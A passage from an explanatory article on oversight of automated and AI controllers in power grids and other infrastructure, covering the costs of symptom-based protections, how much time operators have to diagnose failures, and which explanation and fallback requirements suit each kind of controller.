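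These protections have drawbacks. If corrections are limited to 0.5 percent per step, a voltage controller acting alone would need eight steps to remove a real error of 4 percent. Without the limit, it would reduce the error to 0.16 percent in two steps. Keeping 20 MW of a 100 MW line in reserve makes a fifth of its capacity unavailable all year, to guard against an overload that may happen once every two years.

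A more serious objection is that the response to a symptom can be wrong for some faults. If a tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator ruptures, injected water keeps leaking out of the reactor's cooling system and can carry radioactivity with it. Operators have to find the damaged generator, isolate it and eventually stop the injection, so nuclear procedures still include diagnosis for such accidents. On a grid, operators responding to a voltage sensor that reads too high would lower a voltage that was already normal.

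Treating one symptom can also make another worse. Before the 2025 blackout, Spanish operators reduced oscillations on the grid with steps that tended to raise the voltage. When generators then disconnected because of high voltage, they were also responding to a symptom without a diagnosis.

Symptom-based protections also leave the cause in place. The two voltage controllers would keep swinging within their limits and wearing out equipment, perhaps for months. Someone would still have to diagnose the interaction to stop it, but would have weeks to do so instead of minutes.

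### Matching the conditions to the controller

According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA's proposed aviation rules classify AI systems by how much authority they have and also by their safety impact. Rules for infrastructure controllers should also consider how much time operators have to diagnose a failure.

| Controller | Time available | Most useful requirements | Who needs explanations |
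|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control in an inverter | Milliseconds | Fixed limits, automatic fallback, complete recordings | Developers and investigators |
| Applications that adjust a radio network | Often less than a second | Joint tests before installation, fixed limits, synchronised logs | Network engineers |
| Traffic signals | Seconds to minutes | Fixed safety rules, a maximum wait, fallback to a simple timing plan | Traffic engineers |
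| Rerouting power around an overload | Minutes | All six conditions, plus a symptom-based procedure | Dispatchers |
| Day-ahead planning | Hours | Accurate explanations, tests for interactions, an independent power-flow calculation | Planners |

EASA's concept paper acknowledges that a user in a time-critical situation neither needs nor benefits from a real-time explanation. A crew test would therefore be the wrong measure for a controller that acts within milliseconds. The first three conditions still matter to developers and investigators, but a warning that the controller faces conditions it cannot handle has to trigger the fallback automatically.

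Explanations are most useful when operators have minutes to respond, but evidence about that situation is also the hardest to collect, because only crews can provide it. Longer explanations are not necessarily better. The European Commission describes a project, TAPAS, that tested explanations with air traffic controllers for a week. One of its representatives said that beyond a certain point, exhaustive explanations add no value because they are too complex, and users have to trust the underlying logic. At that point, a crew can no longer use the explanation to find an error.

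Planners working a day ahead have time to rerun the power-flow calculation, compare alternatives and question an explanation. But if their plan goes wrong the next day, the dispatchers on shift have only minutes to respond and may not know why the planners chose it. Dispatchers should receive the plan with the conditions it depends on, such as the expected demand and the lines that must stay in service.
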